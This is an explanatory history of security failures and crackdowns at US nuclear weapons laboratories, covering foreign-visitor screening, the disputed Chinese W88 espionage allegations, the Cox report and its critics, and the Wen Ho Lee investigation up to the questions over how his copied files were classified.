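# Security crackdowns at US national laboratories and their effects on science

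## How the weapons laboratories worked before 1999

In 1999, after allegations that China had stolen American nuclear warhead designs, the US government sharply tightened security at its weapons laboratories. New rules covered staff, computers and foreign scientists, and researchers warned that the laboratories would lose talent and collaborators as a result. Los Alamos, the oldest of the laboratories, shut down for a time in 2004, and bans based on nationality returned in 2025 and 2026. People now make similar arguments about secrecy and openness at companies that develop advanced AI.

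### Owners and contractors

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the country's national laboratories, of which there were about thirty in the late 1990s. Three of them, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, design and maintain nuclear weapons. In its 1997 audit *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, described how the three divide the work. Los Alamos was founded in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the first atomic bomb. It covers about 43 square miles, handles plutonium, and works on every phase of weapons research and design. Livermore opened in 1952 and does similar design work on one square mile. Sandia, founded in 1949, engineers every part of a weapon except the nuclear explosive.

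DOE paid the University of California to run Los Alamos and Livermore, and the defence company Lockheed Martin to run Sandia. The scientists therefore worked for a university or a company, but on government property and under government security rules. In mid-1998 the three sites had roughly 21,000 contract employees between them, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), whose review of laboratory security is usually called the Rudman report after the board's chairman, former senator Warren Rudman.

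This arrangement made it hard to say who was in charge of security. Congress had created DOE in 1977 out of more than 40 agencies and organisations, and until early 1999 Sandia answered to nine DOE security offices. According to a 1998 government review cited by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, DOE had no adequate way to reward or punish a contractor over day-to-day security, short of cancelling the contract.

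Most DOE laboratories had little classified research to protect. Fermilab in Illinois and the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center had none, and physicists from many countries ran experiments on their machines. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Brookhaven had some classified projects and could secure individual buildings or rooms for them. The weapons laboratories had far more to protect, but only about 25 to 30% of their research was classified, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (1999), a panel of outside advisers. The rest included climate modelling, biomedicine, astrophysics and materials science. Any rule that applied to a whole weapons laboratory would therefore mostly affect people doing unclassified work.

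### Secrets and clearances

The central legal category at these sites is Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons information. Most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created. A warhead calculation that a physicist works out on a notepad is therefore secret before anyone else has seen it.

Seeing the most sensitive of this material requires a Q clearance, which DOE grants after a background investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Secrets, Science Are Volatile Mixture at Los Alamos Lab* reported that 9,243 people at Los Alamos held one in 1999, all of them US citizens. That was more than the laboratory's full-time workforce of 7,137, because retirees and postgraduate students held clearances too.

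DOE's own inspectors had said for years that there were too many security clearances. In 1990 and 1991 the department's inspector general found that one weapons laboratory had obtained Q clearances for more than 2,000 employees who had no need of classified information. According to a 1992 report to the Secretary of Energy, this happened because the laboratories' policy was to clear everybody, whatever their job. Some people held clearances only for convenience, in some cases to shorten their walk from the car park.

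People are supposed to have both a clearance and a "need to know" before they see a secret, meaning that their work requires that particular secret. Chris Mechels, a computer-security specialist who left Los Alamos in 1994, told The Christian Science Monitor (*The difficulty of keeping secrets in modern labs*) that he had walked into a classified screening of a nuclear test film, with popcorn, where nobody checked for need to know. The laboratory's security director, Stanley Busboom, discounted the criticism. One man's recollection is thin evidence about a whole site, but it fits the inspectors' findings about clearances.

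### Fences and partitions

The laboratories kept secret and open work apart by dividing their grounds into zones. Anyone could enter the open areas, such as museums and cafeterias. Controlled areas required a badge and held no classified work. They could hold unclassified information that DOE considered sensitive, such as export-controlled technology or company secrets. Classified work took place in security areas behind guards and further barriers. At Los Alamos, a worker entering a security area had to show a picture badge and put a palm on a reader.

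Foreign visitors mostly stayed in the controlled areas, where some had unescorted access around the clock. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board reported that by the spring of 1999, citizens of countries on DOE's watch list could never enter the security areas. Other foreigners needed an escort there, and while any uncleared person was inside, everyone nearby had to stop classified work, even behind a closed office door.

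Many scientists did both classified and unclassified work. One Los Alamos group built a satellite to detect illegal nuclear tests and also used it to study lightning. Its members discussed the physics freely but moved into a secure area to discuss the weapons application. Geoff Reeves, a space scientist there, told The Christian Science Monitor that basic science was mostly unclassified and that secrecy began with its applications.

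Computers were harder to secure. By 1999 Los Alamos had separate machines for secret work, including Blue Mountain, a supercomputer whose 48 linked servers were labelled "Secret Restricted Data". Busboom said that the classified and unclassified computers were not electronically linked, but people could still move files between them. In 1986, DOE inspectors at one weapons laboratory had warned that any authorised user could strip the classification from a secret file without detection and move it from the secure partition to the open one. A 1994 internal review found that users of unclassified machines were still compromising classified information, and DOE's analysts reported many more cases in 1998. In April 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson confirmed that classified weapons codes at Los Alamos had ended up on an unclassified system.

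### Why the end of testing mattered

Until 1992 the laboratories could check a weapon by exploding one underground. That year the United States declared a moratorium on nuclear tests, and in 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The warheads stayed in service and kept ageing, so designers needed another way to tell whether they would still work. The Stockpile Stewardship Program, which replaced testing, combines computer models of a nuclear explosion with laboratory measurements of how plutonium and other materials change over time.

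This drew the weapons scientists closer to the outside world. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999), by a committee of senior scientists, gives two reasons. First, good models depend on advances in computer science, hydrodynamics (the study of how fluids move), lasers and materials, and DOE's laboratories perform only 1 to 2% of the world's research and development. Second, without tests, confidence in the weapons depends on the judgement of the people who study them, and the laboratories had to compete with universities and industry for those people. They offered recruits open research, with publication and outside colleagues, alongside the secret work. The committee expected first-rate researchers to turn down a career spent entirely "behind the fence".

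Many of the potential recruits were not US citizens. Foreign nationals made up about 46% of graduate students in US science and engineering programmes, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, and the two largest groups came from China and India, both on DOE's watch list. Foreign nationals could not hold a Q clearance, but their unclassified work could still matter to the weapons programme. Natalia Zaitseva, a Russian scientist, helped Livermore develop a faster way of growing the crystals needed for the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser then under construction for fusion experiments. The new method took about six weeks, while the old one took two years and often produced crystals of the wrong size or quality.

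The same shift made the laboratories' computers more attractive to spies. A country that could not test its own designs would gain a great deal from American simulation research, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board ranked that research particularly high among the targets of foreign spies.

### The foreign visitor programme

DOE admitted foreign nationals to unclassified work through its foreign visits and assignments programme. Visits lasted up to 30 days. Longer stays were assignments, which could last up to two years and be extended. About a quarter of the foreign nationals who came to the weapons laboratories were on assignments.

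Extra rules applied to people from "sensitive countries", which DOE listed because of concerns about national security, nuclear proliferation, regional instability or support for terrorism. In 1999 the list had 22 countries, including Russia, China and India. DOE's rules required a background check on every assignee from these countries before the assignment began. For short visits, the laboratories had to submit the visitors' names, and DOE's counterintelligence staff decided whom to check. A check meant searching the files of agencies such as the FBI and the CIA for problems such as links to a foreign intelligence service. A bad result rarely kept anyone out, but DOE might require closer escort, shorten the stay or put certain buildings and topics off limits.

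A second set of rules covered "sensitive subjects", unclassified topics that might still help a weapons programme. DOE headquarters had to approve any visit that involved one, whatever the visitor's nationality.

The number of foreign visitors to the weapons laboratories rose steeply after the Cold War ended. According to *Problems in DOE's Foreign Visitor Program Persist* (Fultz, 1998), a senior GAO official's testimony to Congress, the laboratories received about 3,800 foreign visitors a year in 1986–87, including 513 from sensitive countries. In 1994–96 they received about 6,400 a year, including 1,824 from sensitive countries. By 1998 the total had reached 7,600, about a third of them from sensitive countries. Los Alamos alone had nearly 3,000 that year. About 275 were Chinese, according to the Los Angeles Times, and about 100 of those stayed to do unclassified research.

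Weapons-laboratory staff also travelled abroad, making 5,799 official trips in 1998, nearly a third of them to sensitive countries. Some of these trips were for security work. Los Alamos teams were helping to secure nuclear material at about 50 sites in Russia and other former Soviet republics, and they could hardly expect Russian laboratories to admit them if Los Alamos turned Russians away.

### Warnings before the scandal

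In October 1988 GAO published its first major audit of the visitor programme. About 10% of a group of 637 visitors from sensitive countries had ties to organisations suspected of nuclear weapons work, and DOE had requested no background data on them. DOE accepted the audit's recommendations and revised its rules in 1989 and 1992 but, as Fultz told Congress, never fully carried out the recommendations.

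In 1994 DOE excused Los Alamos and Sandia from requesting checks on visitors who would neither enter a security area nor discuss a sensitive subject. The two laboratories had complained about the cost of the checks and about backlogs that had forced them to cancel some visits. Livermore did not ask for the exemption, so the three laboratories' records for the next audit, in 1997, allow a rough comparison between laboratories with and without it.

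| Laboratory | Share checked | Background checks obtained | Visits from sensitive countries, 1994–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 44% | 700 | 1,602 |
| Los Alamos | 5% | 139 | 2,714 |
| Sandia | 5% | 53 | 1,156 |
| All three | 16% | 892 | 5,472 |

DOE checked 199 of the 1,464 visitors from China in those years, according to Government Executive's (1997) report on the audit. GAO also documented 13 cases in which people with suspected intelligence connections had entered Los Alamos or Sandia without a check. Its auditors found that one laboratory had left boxes marked as sensitive in a hallway open to foreign visitors, and another had mailed a newsletter containing classified information to 11 foreign nationals.

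The auditors and the laboratories disagreed most over which visits involved sensitive subjects. The laboratories had flagged 72 visits for review. GAO examined 167 others and found many that appeared to need review too, including 16 visits and assignments at Livermore on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a pellet of fuel. The technique is used in both energy and weapons research. Laboratory managers replied that most of this work was unclassified and that scientists around the world already published it. DOE's export-control officials answered that sensitivity depends on what a particular country still lacks, which the scientist hosting a visitor would not know. DOE had no criteria precise enough to settle the disagreement, but in 1996 Livermore and Sandia began having a technically qualified official review visit requests.

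The public evidence shows that screening was weak, but not how much harm this caused. The audits measured whether people followed the rules, not whether secrets leaked. GAO could not confirm that any of the 13 visitors had compromised US security, and the CIA and FBI refused to give it the data it needed to look further. DOE thought the auditors overrated background checks, a fair objection since a bad result seldom barred anyone. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board heard of no known case of espionage by a foreign visitor, though it did know of cleared employees who had compromised secrets. GAO's auditors, however, had received classified briefings on recent cases of "possible theft or compromise" in which foreign nationals played a prominent role. The two accounts are compatible if nobody ever proved those cases.

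Warnings about insiders were just as old but drew less attention. DOE's annual report to the president for 1987 said that a trusted employee with access to secrets could be harder to guard against than any outsider. Yet in 1996 the department spent only about $3.2 million across its headquarters and field sites on counterintelligence, which means detecting and thwarting foreign spies.

The White House intervened after DOE officials briefed the national security adviser in July 1997 on suspected Chinese espionage. In September, an interagency board reported that serious failings had been on record for at least ten years and that DOE had acted on few of the recommendations for fixing them. On 11 February 1998, President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61, which created a separate counterintelligence office at DOE under a senior FBI official, with direct access to the Secretary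 of Energy. The directive also made laboratory directors responsible for counterintelligence at their sites and required DOE to include performance measures for it in the laboratory contracts.

Carrying it out took more than a year, a delay that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board blamed partly on resistance inside DOE. The new counterintelligence chief finished his study on 1 July 1998, the day after the Secretary of Energy resigned, and the next secretary did not take office until August. DOE sent the laboratories its implementation plan on 4 March 1999. Four days later, Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a computer scientist whom the FBI was investigating over the suspected loss of warhead data to China.

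## The allegations of Chinese espionage and the evidence for them, 1995–1999

The suspicion that eventually fell on Lee began with a series of underground nuclear tests that China conducted between 1992 and 1996, apparently to develop warheads that were smaller and lighter but still powerful. China's older warheads were roughly equivalent to American designs of the 1950s, and only large missiles could carry them. Lighter ones would fit on missiles launched from trucks or submarines, which are hard for an enemy to find and destroy. American officials disagreed about whether Chinese scientists had made this advance alone or with the help of stolen American designs.

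### The walk-in and the W88

In 1995 a walk-in, the intelligence term for a stranger who volunteers information, approached the CIA outside China and handed over an official Chinese document marked "Secret". The document, reportedly from 1988, contained design information on the American W88 warhead and technical information on five others.

The W88 was the newest warhead in the US arsenal. It sits on the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, and has two stages, with a first nuclear device setting off a second, much more powerful one. According to the Arms Control Association, it has an explosive force of about 500 kilotons, some 30 times that of the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945. Yet its re-entry vehicle, the cone-shaped shell that carries it back through the atmosphere, is less than six feet tall and 22 inches across at the base. A country trying to shrink its own warheads would want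 to know how the Americans had made theirs so small.

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in. This was puzzling, because the document revealed that China had American secrets. *China*, a Congressional Research Service review of the affair, lists several explanations suggested at the time. China might have wanted to make its agent look credible, to advertise the strength of its nuclear force, or to set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States. It might have hoped that the resulting suspicion would make Chinese students return home. A rival of China might have planted the document, the walk-in might have sold it for money, or someone in Beijing might have made a mistake.

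CIA analysts and others who examined the document still judged that it contained American warhead design information, some of which remained classified. The document showed that China had this information, but not who had supplied it or from where. A group of Los Alamos scientists later re-examined the walk-in's papers and concluded that they contained fairly basic specifications, meant for manufacturers of re-entry vehicles rather than for weapons designers.

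### How the search narrowed to Los Alamos

In July 1995, DOE's intelligence office, under Notra Trulock, told the FBI of its preliminary view that China had penetrated the department. Trulock then assembled a working group to test that view, made up of weapons designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and analysts from the intelligence agencies. The group took the case's code name, Kindred Spirit. The FBI declined Trulock's invitation to take part.

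*The Bellows Report* (2000), a review for the attorney general by a team under the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, is the fullest account of what happened next. Its chapter *The Predicate* covers the factual basis for the investigation. The working group held its last meeting on 7 September 1995 and recorded its conclusions in nine points on two pages. The public version of the review omits most of their wording but describes their substance. The designers agreed that China had obtained some classified information, which had helped it see what was achievable and avoid unproductive approaches. They also thought China might have made its advances independently.

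The FBI never received the nine points. On 31 October 1995, officials from DOE's intelligence office briefed the bureau with no weapons designer present and presented their own view as the experts' conclusion. The FBI believed that the experts had confirmed a much larger loss than they had, and so it spent years, in the reviewers' words, "investigating the wrong crime".

The size of the loss determined who could have caused it. Los Alamos had designed the W88, and the intelligence office's broad description of the loss pointed towards the small group there who knew the design in detail. But contractors, Defense Department employees and DOE staff at sites across the country had access to the limited information that the designers had identified, and the reviewers thought that this larger group was just as likely to contain the source. Some Los Alamos members of the working group also believed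 that the leak had come from their own laboratory and kept steering the discussion back there.

DOE then conducted a preliminary investigation, with a single investigator of its own and an FBI agent on loan. It finished on 28 May 1996. The investigators compared the people who had worked on the W88 with those who had travelled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. The Bellows chapter *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* lists what they left out:

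- They broke Los Alamos down into individual groups and offices in their final report, but treated no other site in that detail.
- They considered three divisions at Livermore and then eliminated all of them.
- They had planned to cover Sandia and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, but neither appeared in the final report as a place to investigate.
- They named DOE's headquarters and its Albuquerque office as holders of the information, but investigated neither.
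- They had no authority over the Defense Department or other agencies, and gave the FBI no list of places outside DOE that held the data.

Some of the records needed did not exist because the Department of Energy had not required its sites to keep permanent records of foreign travel in the years in question.

Even with complete records, the comparison would have been weak evidence. Los Alamos had many W88 specialists, and the US government had approved contacts between its scientists and China's. A search for people with both access and Chinese contacts was therefore likely to find somebody at Los Alamos whether or not the leak had occurred there. The search identified Wen Ho Lee, whose name had been in DOE's files on the case since June 1995, before the inquiry started. The reviewers thought that Lee warranted investigation and found no evidence of racial bias in his selection, but they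 concluded that he and his wife should never have been the only suspects. The FBI opened a full investigation on 30 May 1996, and nobody there questioned DOE's account until December 1998.

### The Cox Report and its critics

The public learned of the W88 case because of a congressional inquiry that began with satellites. In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee to investigate whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets while using them to launch satellites. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, chaired the committee of five Republicans and four Democrats. Its staff learned of the W88 loss only in mid-October. The committee heard testimony on it on 12 November and 16 December, and unanimously approved a classified report on 30 December. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* therefore describes the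 record on warheads as much thinner than the record on satellites.

Newspapers began reporting the W88 case in January 1999, and the committee released a declassified version of its report on 25 May. The report claimed that China had stolen classified information on seven types of US warhead. Five of them, the W62, W76, W78, W87 and W88, were the only types then deployed on long-range US missiles. The others were the W56, from an older long-range missile, and the W70, from a short-range one. One version of the W70 was a neutron bomb, which releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. The committee also judged that Chinese spies "almost certainly" still had access to the weapons laboratories.

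By then the intelligence agencies had published a more cautious assessment. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), issued on 21 April, summarised the work of a team from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and other agencies, along with weapons designers from the three laboratories. A panel of outside experts led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the findings and agreed with them. Some people in Washington had wanted an outside check because they feared officials would play down the losses to protect President Clinton's policy of closer relations with China.

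Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation published a long critique in December 1999. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) examined the committee's claims one at a time. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons. The critics knew the subject well, but some had ties to the laboratories under attack. One worked at Livermore, and the editor had once run it. They also had only the public version of the committee's report and acknowledged that classified evidence might support some of its conclusions.

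| Cox committee, May 1999 | CIA damage assessment, April 1999 | Johnston and colleagues, December 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| China stole classified information on seven warheads, including the W88 | China obtained classified weapons information by espionage, but the agencies could not determine how much | The public evidence consists of a walk-in with some data on one warhead |
| The thefts saved China years of work | Espionage "probably accelerated" China's programme, but nobody can separate its contribution from that of other sources | The committee gave no evidence for the years saved |
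| China now has design information on a par with America's | Significant deficiencies remain in China's programme | This is extremely unlikely, since Chinese weapons are less advanced by almost every measure |
| China's next generation of warheads will use stolen design information | The information is useful for future designs, but China has deployed no new nuclear weapons so far | New designs need nuclear tests, which China has promised not to conduct |
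| Scientific visits and exchanges help China collect secrets | Contact with foreign scientists was one of several sources | The committee tied no security lapse to unclassified exchanges |

### Why the assessments differed

Much of the disagreement was about what China had obtained. The committee said that China had stolen "design information" and might have detailed documents and blueprints. According to the Congressional Research Service, the intelligence agencies found that China had acquired basic design information on several modern re-entry vehicles, including the Trident II's, and a variety of weapon design concepts. The agencies did not know whether it had any blueprints. A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that American experts could not determine how much China had got from espionage, or how important it was.

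Even without a blueprint, knowing that a particular design concept works lets weapon designers abandon less promising ones, and the intelligence agencies thought that China had benefited in this way. Copying a warhead would require much more information. Panofsky thought it extremely improbable that a country could reproduce a design from partial information without the drawings, but plausible that China could use the same principles to improve its own weapons. He added that the Chinese warhead that had prompted the comparison appeared to be larger than the W88 and was nothing like a copy of it.

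The Cox committee's text was less confident than its headline claims. The committee acknowledged that China would face considerable technical difficulties in exactly replicating the W88, and that the many unknowns made it hard to say how far the losses had speeded up China's programme. Its main argument that they had a large effect was based on the number of nuclear tests. China had conducted only 45 between 1964 and 1996, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. The committee considered this too few for China to have developed advanced warheads alone. The low number is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it does not identify any stolen secret, and the designers in the Kindred Spirit group, who had seen the intelligence, still thought China might have made the advance independently.

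Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, also believed that China had made important advances without spying. He reported the Chinese scientists' account in an unpublished book that became the subject of a lawsuit against the US government. The scientists said they had started work on miniature warheads in the 1970s but, for lack of supercomputers, did not succeed until a test on 25 September 1992. Stillman had unusually good access, but his sources had an obvious reason to claim credit for the advances.

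The Stanford critics' argument from the test ban was weaker. They were probably right that China, which signed the treaty in 1996, could not confidently field an entirely new warhead without testing. But China had already tested smaller warheads between 1992 and 1996, and the ban would not stop it from deploying a design it had finished by then, including one that had benefited from American information.

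They did find some plain errors in the committee's report. The committee said that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three types and later withdrawn them. The mistake had no bearing on whether China had stolen the design, but it was part of one of the report's most prominent accusations. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that the report was factually accurate and that almost all its important findings rested on classified information. That may be true, but the secrecy left the public unable to check claims about most of the seven warheads.

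China rejected all the accusations. In a statement on 15 July 1999, its government said that it had developed its own neutron bomb and miniature warheads, and that the size, weight and shape of all seven American warheads were available in public documents. A government accused of spying would be expected to deny it whether or not it was guilty. A good deal of information about the warheads was public, but the statement did not explain how a Chinese document came to contain information that was still secret.

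The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed laboratory security in June 1999, largely accepted the intelligence agencies' assessment. It rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that China had nearly duplicated the W88.

### Visitors and travelling scientists

Of the allegations, those about scientific exchange affected the laboratories' foreign staff and guests most directly. The Cox committee argued that China gathered small pieces of information from many people and assembled the pieces at home. It said Chinese scientists would show some knowledge of American work in conversation, hoping their hosts would fill in the gaps. Managers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, had visited American weapons laboratories at least twice in the mid-to-late 1990s, and the committee said they came partly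 to collect intelligence.

The clearest examples in the public report, however, involve Americans who travelled to China. Peter Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist unrelated to Wen Ho Lee, had worked at Los Alamos. In December 1997 he pleaded guilty to giving Chinese scientists classified information during a trip in January 1985. He had answered questions and drawn diagrams about laser fusion, one of the subjects that GAO's auditors later thought sensitive at Livermore. DOE declassified information on the laser device in 1993. Lee also admitted to the FBI that, in a lecture in Beijing in May 1997, he had discussed secret research on detecting submarines. The Defense Department did not want that research discussed in court, and prosecutors did not charge him over it. He received a year in a halfway house, a $20,000 fine and 3,000 hours of community service.

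In another case, Chinese scientists pressed a visiting American for the solution to a weapons problem. He knew the answer was classified, so he offered an analogy instead, and realised at once from their reaction that he had said too much. The committee presented this as an example of how China exploited exchanges, and it does show that a conversation between scientists can reveal a secret. But keeping Chinese visitors out of Los Alamos would not have prevented this disclosure, because a cleared American made it while abroad.

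The committee said its classified report contained further examples of Americans passing on useful information in these exchanges. Johnston and colleagues replied that the government had closely controlled the official programme of the 1990s, which covered arms control and the protection of nuclear material. An interagency group approved every topic, counterintelligence officers took part, and only two people at each weapons laboratory worked on the programme. These controls applied only to that programme, not to the laboratories' other foreign visitors. The committee was right that the government had never properly weighed the risks of visits and exchanges against the benefits.

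### Established, plausible and unproven

By the end of 1999 there was good evidence that China had obtained some classified American nuclear weapons information through espionage, including information about the W88. The intelligence agencies, their outside reviewers and the Kindred Spirit designers all accepted that China had acquired secrets. Peter Lee's guilty plea established that a former laboratory scientist had deliberately disclosed information in one case, though that case did not involve the W88.

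The stolen information could plausibly have saved China time, especially by showing its designers which approaches would work. Some of it could also plausibly have come from a weapons laboratory, since the laboratories were obvious targets and had poor security. The FBI had earlier investigated a Livermore scientist suspected of passing neutron bomb secrets to China around the late 1970s. He lost his job, but prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge him.

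Nobody showed publicly that China had W88 blueprints, had copied the warhead, or had matched America's weapons knowledge. Nobody showed that the W88 information had come from Los Alamos, either. The FBI widened its search in April 1999. By October 2000 it was looking mainly at the Pentagon and its contractors, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Intelligence agencies had by then concluded that Chinese spies had taken more secrets about missiles, including the heat shield, than about nuclear weapons.

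No public evidence linked the loss of any warhead secret to a foreign visitor at a weapons laboratory. The suspects in the three main public cases were all US scientists born in Taiwan who had worked at the laboratories. Congress and DOE nevertheless imposed new restrictions on both foreign visitors and the laboratories' own staff.

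## The Wen Ho Lee case, 1996–2006

Lee grew up in Taiwan, earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering at Texas A&M University and became a US citizen in 1974. He joined Los Alamos in 1978. From 1982 he worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons and had the tightest security at the laboratory. He worked there on the computer codes that designers use to simulate an explosion. The FBI had already looked into him twice by May 1996, when DOE named him as the most likely source of the W88 leak.

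### Two earlier investigations

In December 1982 Lee called the former Livermore scientist whom the FBI suspected of passing neutron bomb secrets to China. The bureau was tapping the man's phone and heard Lee offer to find out who had "squealed" on him. When agents questioned Lee the following year, he said he did not know the man. He changed his account after learning that they had proof of the call.

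The fullest public history of these early contacts is the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). It records Lee's explanation that he thought the man was in trouble for sending unclassified papers to nuclear researchers in Taiwan, as Lee himself had been doing. The papers Lee sent were under export controls and stamped "no foreign dissemination". Lee then helped the FBI with its case against the other scientist and took a polygraph test. The bureau considered the result satisfactory and closed his file in March 1984. DOE's security office had recommended taking him off sensitive work, but he stayed in X Division.

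In 1994 a senior Chinese weapons designer visited Los Alamos and greeted Lee as someone he knew. Lee had never reported meeting him, though DOE's rules required it. After also hearing that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, the FBI opened a second inquiry, but set it aside in November 1995 because DOE's W88 warhead inquiry was beginning to focus on him. This was a serious mistake, because the allegation about codes was the one that might have led agents to his computer.

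A monitoring program at Los Alamos flagged Lee in 1993 for moving unusually large amounts of data, but nobody told the FBI. The program flagged about 180 users a week, and DOE later said that many scientists were transferring files at the time because the laboratory was changing its computer systems.

### The refused surveillance request

The FBI gave the new investigation few people and little attention. For much of the period, the case was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence work, according to the Attorney General's Review Team in the opening chapter of the Bellows report, *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*.

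In November 1996 FBI agents asked DOE for access to Lee's computer. The year before, he had signed a form consenting to monitoring, but the DOE official who handled the request did not find it. FBI lawyers decided they needed a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets a secret court authorise surveillance of suspected foreign agents. Bellows's team later concluded that the bureau could have searched the files without a warrant at any time from 1994.

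To get the warrant, the government had to show probable cause to believe that Lee was working for a foreign power. The FBI pointed to his visits in 1986 and 1988 to the Beijing institute that designs China's nuclear weapons, his unreported acquaintance with the Chinese designer, his help with unclassified codes and his false answers about the 1982 call. On 12 August 1997 the Justice Department's intelligence office declined to send the application to the court. Its lawyers said the FBI had not shown that Lee and his wife gave China the W88 information and had little evidence that they were spying at the time.

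FBI director Louis Freeh sent a deputy to appeal to Attorney General Janet Reno, according to a senator's remarks in the Congressional Record (2000). Reno's office gave the appeal to an official with almost no experience of such applications. He upheld the refusal, and nobody told Reno.

The senators on the subcommittee thought the refusal plainly wrong because the lawyers had demanded something close to proof of guilt. Bellows's team agreed that the application met the legal standard on its face. But the application relied partly on DOE's account of what China had obtained, which the lawyers did not know was misleading. The reviewers said that, with hindsight, nobody could have put the application before a court.

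On the day of the refusal, Freeh told DOE that it should no longer leave Lee's access in place for the sake of the investigation. DOE took no action until December 1998. Until then, Lee could enter a vault holding some 50,000 classified documents and use the division's secret computers.

### Polygraphs, leaks and dismissal

DOE decided to question Lee itself when he returned from a trip to Taiwan in December 1998. The subcommittee suspected that the department wanted to act before the Cox committee exposed its earlier delays. The interview included a polygraph test, which records physical signs such as pulse and breathing while a person answers questions. Examiners must interpret the charts, and in Lee's case they disagreed.

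| Test | Who read it | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 1998, by a DOE contractor | The contractor's examiners | Passed |
| The same charts, by 2 February 1999 | FBI specialists | Inconclusive at best on whether he had ever committed espionage |
| 10 February 1999, by the FBI, first set of questions | FBI examiner | Inconclusive |
| 10 February 1999, reworded questions on weapons codes and the W88 | FBI examiner | Deceptive |

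Because of the first reading, FBI agents in Albuquerque told headquarters that they seriously doubted Lee was the right suspect, and the bureau considered closing the case. The error took more than a month to correct, largely because the FBI did not press DOE for the charts.

Lee also admitted in the December interview that Chinese weapons scientists had asked him for classified information in 1988 and that he had never reported the approach. Los Alamos barred him from his section of X Division and moved him to T Division, in an unsecured part of the site. By 10 February he had tried 18 times to get back into X Division, once at 3:30 in the morning on Christmas Eve. He also persuaded a computer help desk, whose staff did not know about the ban, to restore his account, and he began deleting files. After the February test he told agents that he had helped Chinese scientists solve a mathematical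 problem. He conceded that the solution could be useful in weapons work but said he had given them nothing classified.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 7 January 1999 that the main suspect in the loss of warhead secrets worked at a DOE laboratory, and in early March The New York Times described a breach at Los Alamos. FBI agents rushed to interrogate Lee a final time on 7 March. They reminded him of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States had executed for espionage, but he admitted nothing. Los Alamos dismissed him the next day. DOE said he had failed to safeguard classified material and had been in contact with people from a sensitive country. The Associated Press published his name, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told The New York Times that Lee had "stonewalled" investigators.

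The public therefore first heard of Lee as the suspect in the W88 case. In September 1999 the government quietly opened a new investigation into the W88 loss, separate from its investigation of Lee, but did not announce that he was apparently no longer a suspect.

### What Lee copied

Lee had agreed on 5 March to a search of his offices. Agents found a notebook with a one-page list of files that he kept on the laboratory's open network. A physicist from X Division recognised the names as those of weapons design files. Most of the files had recently disappeared from the network, and specialists spent the rest of March recovering them from an archive.

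Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Statement for the Record*, their joint testimony to two Senate committees, described how Lee had moved the files in 1993 and 1994:

1. Working on the secure network, he saved the files with a typed command that labelled them unclassified.
2. He sent them to the open network through a computer called Machine C. Scientists used it legitimately to return unclassified work that they had run on the more powerful secure machines.
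3. He went to a colleague outside X Division, who had a tape drive, and copied the files from the open network onto portable tapes.

The downloading took nearly 40 hours, spread over 70 days. The files came to about 806 megabytes, which the government compared to 400,000 pages. Lee exploited the kind of weakness that DOE inspectors had reported at one weapons laboratory in 1986. He made another tape in 1997, with more recent data on nuclear testing. That was easier because Los Alamos had started letting users attach tape drives directly to secure computers.

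The collection included the codes that simulate a nuclear explosion, the test data that designers use to check them, and files giving the exact dimensions and geometry of American warheads. While the files were on the open network, anyone who had Lee's user number and password could have reached them over the internet.

Investigators concluded that ten tapes had held classified material. They found three in Lee's T Division office, including one from which he had erased the classified files in February 1999, but the other seven were missing. Just before his plea hearing, Lee disclosed that he had also made copies, so 14 or more tapes might be unaccounted for. He swore that he had destroyed them all and had never let anyone else see them. The subcommittee still listed the tapes as missing in December 2001. Lee had told investigators that they were in his office on the day of the first polygraph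 test, when the FBI could have recovered them.

Lee maintained that he had wanted backups of his work. His colleagues were prepared to testify that no job at the laboratory required such a collection, much of which had little to do with his own duties. Prosecutors also had some evidence that he had been looking for work abroad. The FBI interviewed more than 1,000 witnesses and found no direct evidence that he had passed classified information to a foreign government.

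### Marked files and secret files

When Lee copied the files, Los Alamos handled much of the material as PARD ("protect as restricted data"), a category for large volumes of computer data that might contain weapons secrets but that nobody had reviewed item by item. Staff had to protect PARD data, though less strictly than documents marked Secret. The government assigned the material a higher classification only after discovering the copying, so the Congressional Research Service described the information as "not classified at the time".

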